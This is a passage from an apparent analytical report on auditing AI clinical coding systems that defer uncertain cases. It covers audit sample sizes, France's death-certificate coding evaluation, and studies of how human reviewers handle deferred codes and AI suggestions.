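Reviewers see only the codes the system defers, so their corrections don't show how often the automated codes are wrong. If reviewers correct 30% of deferred codes, the error rate among the automated codes could be 1% or 10%.

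In the final checks, staff at the French centre reviewed 2,579 certificates coded by the neural network and changed the underlying cause on 27% of them. They had picked certificates that looked inconsistent or were especially important, so 27% can't be taken as the error rate for all the network's codes.

The hospital can avoid this by picking automated codes at random and having an expert check each one against the original record. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors among n codes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and 59 codes, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if the expert finds no errors in 59 codes, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is under 5%. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299 codes with no errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

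The sample has to be larger if the auditor finds errors:

| Errors found | Codes needed to support "under 5%" | Codes needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These sample sizes hardly depend on how many codes the system accepts, so 299 checks are enough for a hospital with a million automated codes. The hospital has to choose the sample size beforehand, because an auditor who finds an error and keeps checking until the results look better gives the system extra chances to pass.

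Many good systems will also fail an audit that uses the smallest sample. If the true error rate is 2%, an audit of 59 codes has only a 30% chance of finding no errors. If the true rate is 0.5%, an audit of 299 codes has a 22% chance of finding none. A hospital that expects to find a few errors should plan for a larger sample from the start.

The arithmetic assumes that the auditor notices every wrong code. An auditor who misses half of them could find none among 59 codes even if the true error rate were almost 10%. Auditors who check only the listed codes will also miss any that the model left out, so for hospital records they need to read the whole note. The simplest method is to draw records at random and count a record as wrong if any of its codes is wrong or missing.

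An audit's results apply only to the period its codes came from. A hospital that audits in the spring and switches to a new code list in October has to audit again. Spreading the checks over the year, with extra ones after each change, would catch problems sooner than one large annual audit.

### Rare codes are too rare to audit one by one

An overall audit can miss a code that is nearly always wrong. If a rare diagnosis makes up one in 10,000 automated codes, a sample of 299 will probably not include it.

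Auditing each code separately isn't practical. Checking each of the 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM 59 times would take more than four million checks, and most codes don't appear 59 times a year in a single hospital. If a code appears ten times and all ten are right, the hospital can only rule out an error rate above about 26% for future cases.

Hospitals can instead pool rare codes, as they would to check calibration. If 300 rare codes together appear 3,000 times, finding no errors in a random sample of 59 of those appearances would support a claim that the group's error rate is under 5%, but would not support that claim for any one code. Similarly, a threshold tested on the pooled codes is supported only for the group as a whole. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aims to control errors within groups of cases, but each group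 still needs enough coded examples to support its own threshold.

For a few codes where mistakes do the most harm, a hospital can have people review every case, whatever the model's confidence.

### France's death certificates

There appears to be no published random audit of the codes a deployed hospital coding system accepts. The closest is CépiDc's evaluation of the system that codes France's death certificates. Rule-based software coded 63% of the certificates CépiDc received for 2022, neural networks coded 24% and people coded 13%. People coded about 35,000 certificates because the neural networks' confidence was low, and another 44,000 that CépiDc drew at random.

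Comparing the AI system's codes with human codes on random samples gives a fair estimate of its errors. Boulet and colleagues combined samples from several years to represent a full year's certificates, then simulated the 2022 process on them. They report that 95.9% of the final codes matched those that the centre's traditional process, without neural networks, would have produced.

That figure covers everything, including certificates that people or the rule-based software coded, which the evaluation counts as agreeing every time. All the disagreements must therefore come from the certificates the neural networks coded:

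| | Exact ICD-10 code | Broad category |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all 865,484 certificates | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| Certificates that disagree | About 35,500 | About 22,500 |
| Share of the 227,467 AI-coded certificates | About 16% | About 10% |

Roughly one in six of the codes that the AI system assigned without human review would differ from a human coder's, compared with one in 25 according to the headline figure. When no cases were deferred to human coders, the system disagreed with them on 18% of the certificates that the rule-based software couldn't code, so deferral improved the automated codes only a little. Some of these disagreements will be mistakes by the human coders, and many of the errors cancel out in national statistics on broad causes of death.

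The centre sends low-confidence certificates to people in stages, aiming for at least 97% agreement within each of 71 broad categories. Boulet and colleagues estimate that the 2022 review reached this goal, but in their evaluation about a third of the categories fell short. Most of these missed by less than two percentage points, but only 83% of the certificates placed in "other external causes" belonged there. The evaluation probably understates agreement slightly because it leaves out the final checks.

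CépiDc also drew 3,636 certificates at random from those left after all the deferrals. The AI system would otherwise have coded these unchecked, so this is almost exactly the audit a hospital would need. The published evaluation took its 2022 certificates from other random samples. A separate error rate for these 3,636 would show directly how well the system's confidence had worked that year. The centre reports on its coding every year, most recently in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025).

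The French results also show why some rare codes should always go to a person. The AI system correctly identified 11 of the 58 deaths from complications of pregnancy or childbirth among the certificates that the rule-based software couldn't code. CépiDc sends maternal deaths to human coders whatever the system's confidence, along with deaths involving HIV and most deaths of young children that the software can't code.

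## What reviewers do with deferred cases

Deferring a wrong code helps only if the reviewer corrects it. Most tests of deferral simulate the reviewer's part. Researchers choose which cases to defer, then either fill in the reference codes, as Seedat and colleagues did for ALIGN, or use answers that people gave earlier without AI. The simulated reviewer is therefore either always right or works exactly as if there were no AI.

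### How accurate a model and a reviewer are together

If reviewers can be wrong, the accuracy of the finished data depends on how well they do on the deferred codes:

accuracy of all codes = coverage × accuracy of the automated codes + deferral rate × reviewer's accuracy on the deferred codes

In the 100-code example based on ALIGN's results, the software accepts 70 codes, 60 of them right, and defers 30. The model alone would get 72 of the 100 right.

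| Reviewer's accuracy on the deferred codes | Deferred codes right after review, of 30 | Accuracy of all 100 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 90% |
| 85% | 25.5 | 85.5% |
| 66.7% | 20 | 80% |
| 40% | 12 | 72% |

The two middle rows are close to the average accuracy of human coders in the UK and Chinese surveys described earlier. Those averages cover all kinds of cases, and reviewers may do worse on deferred ones, which tend to be harder.

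If reviewers code 40% of the deferred cases correctly, deferral doesn't improve accuracy, because the model had already coded 12 of the 30 correctly. A reviewer who approved every code without reading the record would get the same score. Below 40%, reviewers introduce more errors than they fix, so deferral makes the data worse.

A reviewer's accuracy depends on both keeping right codes and fixing wrong ones. A reviewer who keeps all 12 right codes but fixes only 9 of the 18 wrong ones finishes with 21 of 30 right, or 70%. A reviewer who fixes 15 wrong codes but changes 6 right ones to wrong ones also finishes with 21. A hospital would need to record both the errors reviewers fix and the errors they introduce to find out whether they trust the model too much or too little.

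### Clinicians who knew that a model had deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether people given a deferred case work as if there were no AI. In an online survey, they asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat nine patients each, based on real hospital cases. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three yes-or-no decisions, much as a hospital record requires a decision about each code.

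The clinicians treated their first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead them. To continue, they had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

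The researchers, not the model, chose what to defer. They used the known diagnoses to pick out 28 of the model's 135 scores, nearly all of them wrong. They deliberately included a few correct ones, about 11% of the 28, because a real system would defer some correct scores by mistake. Their selection was still much more accurate than any uncertainty score covered so far; in the ALIGN example, 40% of the deferred codes were right. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when nearly all the deferred scores are wrong.

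The table gives the results for the decisions where the model was likely to mislead.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the misleading scores. A simulation that reused the clinicians' unaided decisions would have predicted a missed-treatment rate of 31% instead of the actual 42%.

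The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% was not and could be due to chance. The estimates are still too imprecise to show that accuracy fully recovered. Jabbour and colleagues compared each group with the results without AI and don't report a test of whether 55% differs from 50%. So the evidence that withholding the scores improved accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

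The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors. This affects the comparison with unaided work but not the one between the two randomly assigned groups.

The researchers registered accuracy of diagnosis in advance as their main outcome, but the paper's main results are for treatment. Its appendix reports similar trends for diagnosis. The appendix also reports a mistake in the survey, which showed some clinicians the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. Excluding the repeats did not change the results. The researchers also excluded 13 people who finished suspiciously fast and didn't reply when asked to confirm that they were clinicians.

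### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or they may have given too much weight to the conditions with visible scores, because those came to mind more easily.

Clinicians who have used AI before may be less affected when a model defers. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their work, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose only from 35% to 37%. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference between the groups was significant. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the reason.

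The percentages don't apply directly to coding, because these clinicians were choosing treatments from short case descriptions, while a coder has the whole record and a set of official rules. A coder also usually sees the model's code for a deferred case, whereas the clinicians didn't see the model's answer.

The explanations could still apply when the software accepts some codes in a hospital record and defers others. A reviewer who sees nine accepted codes and one deferred code may assume that the list is otherwise complete, or that the deferred diagnosis is probably absent. Deferring the whole record might avoid this. Jabbour and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. There, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Neither experiment included coders, so a hospital would have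 to compare the two approaches itself.

### Whether to show reviewers the model's code

A suggested code saves the reviewer a search when it is right, but the reviewer may accept it when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. It matters more for deferred cases, because deferral is meant to pick out the cases the model gets wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time. But physicians who were right at first kept their answer only 64.6% of the time when the model's advice was wrong.

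As a rough illustration, we can apply those two rates to ALIGN's 30 deferred codes, assuming a reviewer working alone gets 85% of them right, whether or not the model does.

| Model's code | Deferred codes | Right if the reviewer works alone | Right if the reviewer sees the model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Wrong | 18 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Total | 30 | 25.5 | 21.2 |

Seeing the model's codes lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 85% to 71%, which lowers the accuracy of all 100 codes from 85.5% to about 81%. At these rates, suggestions would help this reviewer only if more than about 76% of them were right. A tool can therefore improve coders' work across all records and still make it worse on the deferred ones.

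Other studies give different rates. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If 40% of the AI's answers were right, as in the ALIGN example, accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points overall. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, it would fall by about half a point.

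*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the experiment with the largest effect, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

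People in these studies weren't told when the AI was unsure of an answer. Reviewers of deferred codes would know it was unsure, which might make them more sceptical. But if the software defers only a few codes and gets most of the rest right, reviewers may come to trust it as the radiologists did. A hospital could find out by giving reviewers a sample of deferred cases whose correct codes are already known, and showing them the model's suggestion for a random half.

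### Guided deferral

Another option is to show the model's reasoning along with its answer. Strong, Men and Noble call this guided deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2025). Their language model reads reports of spinal scans and estimates the probability that a nerve passage has narrowed at a given point in the spine. It also gives the main reason to think the passage has narrowed and the main reason to think it hasn't.

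The researchers tested this guidance on the 30 most uncertain of 540 predictions. The 20 participants were biomedical researchers who didn't specialise in the spine. Participants answered each question before seeing the model's answer. If the two answers matched, they moved on. If not, they read the guidance and could change their answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than they or the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply following it. This is encouraging because the test used the kind of cases a system would defer.

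The test doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Participants saw the guidance only when the model disagreed with them, and the disagreement alone might have made them check the report again. A comparison group told only that the model disagreed would have separated the two effects.

The procedure may also work less well for coding. The spinal questions had yes-or-no answers, so when a participant and the model disagreed, one of them had to be right. When a coder and a model choose different codes from a list of 70,000, both can be wrong. And if they choose the same wrong code, the procedure doesn't trigger a second look.

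Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion should still reduce over-reliance, though it saves less time than showing the suggestion first. Strong and colleagues warn that clinicians need to learn about anchoring (staying close to the first answer they see) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what they already believe). *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a paper on explaining ICD codes, warns that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much or too little.

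### Experiments with professional coders

Several research teams have tested AI assistance with professional clinical coders. In these experiments, coders worked through whole notes or records with the AI's help, rather than reviewing only the codes the software had deferred. The results therefore show how coders use suggestions in general, but not how they handle cases chosen because the model was unsure.

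Gao and colleagues tested their system, CliniCoCo, with nine coders at a Chinese hospital. All nine coded the same 10 records, but each worked in only one of three ways: by hand, with a list of the AI's codes, or with the full system. The full system also highlights the text behind each code, retrieves similar past records and lets coders change the confidence threshold for showing a code.

Coders with either form of AI help took 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30–40% less than coding by hand. Those with the full system were also about three times as good at correcting missing codes as those working by hand, so showing coders the AI's codes may help them find omissions. In interviews, the coders preferred a slightly lower threshold so the system would show them more candidates.

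The benefit varied with the reviewer's experience. Senior coders with the full system reached 95% precision and 95% recall, better than the AI alone. Interns improved the most, by about 25 points on both measures, but still did slightly worse than the AI alone, so on average their changes made its codes less accurate. But the nine coders were divided among three levels of experience and three ways of working, so one unusually good or bad coder could have produced much of this pattern.

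*MKE-Coder* (2025) reports that, in a test on 100 Chinese records, novice coders were 8.7% more accurate with the system than alone, and coders with two to five years' experience were 3.4% more accurate. With an older model, MSMN, the more experienced group did hardly any better than alone. When MKE-Coder rates a code as fully supported by the evidence, its design encourages coders to trust the code and skip the rest of the record. This is risky because a coder who does so can confirm that the proposed code is right but won't find any that the system missed.

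Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, gave 15 coders, nurses and doctors 20 Swedish hospital notes each. For half of the notes, a tool called Easy-ICD suggested five to seven codes. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it on long notes, and 70% with it and 60% without it on short notes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

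The researchers' main finding was that the tool cut the median coding time for long notes by about half but made no significant difference for short ones. However, the groups weren't well matched. All the notes were in Swedish, and one group had six Norwegians and three Swedes, while the other had one Norwegian and five Swedes.

| Median time per note | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
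| Long notes | 270 seconds (mostly Norwegians) | 122 seconds (mostly Swedes) |
| Short notes | 102 seconds (mostly Swedes) | 119 seconds (mostly Norwegians) |

The Swedes may have read the notes faster. Because the groups swapped, we can roughly correct for this. Coders with the tool took 0.45 times as long as those without it on long notes, and 1.17 times as long on short ones. The geometric mean of the two ratios, which cancels any constant difference in speed between the groups, is 0.73. If the tool saved the same share of time on both kinds of note, it saved coders about 27%.

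*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at a hospital in Taiwan. Over 13 weeks, ten certified coders processed 10,688 discharge summaries as part of their normal work. A weekly schedule assigned each coder to work by hand or with one of three AI models. On average, coders took less time with each of the three models than by hand.

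The time saved had little to do with how accurate the models were. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, although its F1 on the trial's records was 0.53 and that of BioMistral, a newer model, was at least 0.75. Even HAN, the weakest model, with an F1 of 0.22, saved time. If coders were faster because the suggestions were right, BioMistral should have saved the most.

Part of the time saved may be due to changes over the course of the trial. Coders used AI for 37% of summaries in October and 91% in December, so most of the coding by hand came early, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a changing workload could have affected the times. Coders may also have checked the records less carefully when they had suggestions. Dai and colleagues write that coders stayed accurate, but their main article doesn't compare the accuracy of codes assigned with and without AI. A hospital that used such a trial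 to plan its review of deferred codes would know how fast its reviewers were but not how many errors they missed.

### Giving reviewers a list of possible codes

A system can also give the reviewer a prediction set (a list of plausible codes) instead of a single code. A longer list means the model is less certain, and the alternatives may save the reviewer from searching for other codes.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set. The researchers set up both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, so the main difference was that prediction sets were longer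 when the model was less certain. In all three tasks, participants with prediction sets were more accurate than those with the top three answers, though people with lists weren't always faster than people with no help.

In another large online experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that prediction sets were no better than a single answer or a fixed-length list for easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small. Deferred codes are more like these unfamiliar images, but their prediction sets will often be large because the model is uncertain.

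People also use the lists in different ways. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe people who choose an answer first and then check whether it is on the list, and others who consider only the answers on the list. The researchers point out that such a list doesn't show which of its answers is most likely, so even a perfectly rational person has no single best way to use it.

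Suppose a coder thinks there is a 50% chance that code A is right, 33% for B and 17% for C, and the system gives a 95% prediction set containing only B and C. If the coder applied the 95% to this case, they would lower A's chance from 50% to 5%. But the 95% is an average over all cases and may be much too high for difficult ones. If the coder has seen something in the record that the model missed, A could still be the best choice.

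Restricting reviewers to the codes on the list is safe only if the list nearly always contains the right one. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set, but ALIGN's candidate lists omit the right code too often for such a rule. In the example, the right code was missing from the list in at least 11 of the 30 deferred cases. A reviewer who could choose only from the list would get at most 19 of the 30 right, and accuracy across all 100 codes could not exceed 79%. With a reviewer who searched freely and was right 85% of the time, it would be 85.5%.

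*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a method in which a person first lists possible answers and an algorithm then combines that list with the model's predictions. The method includes a safeguard against counterfactual harm, meaning harm that would not have occurred without the AI. In clinical coding, this would include removing the right code from the coder's list.
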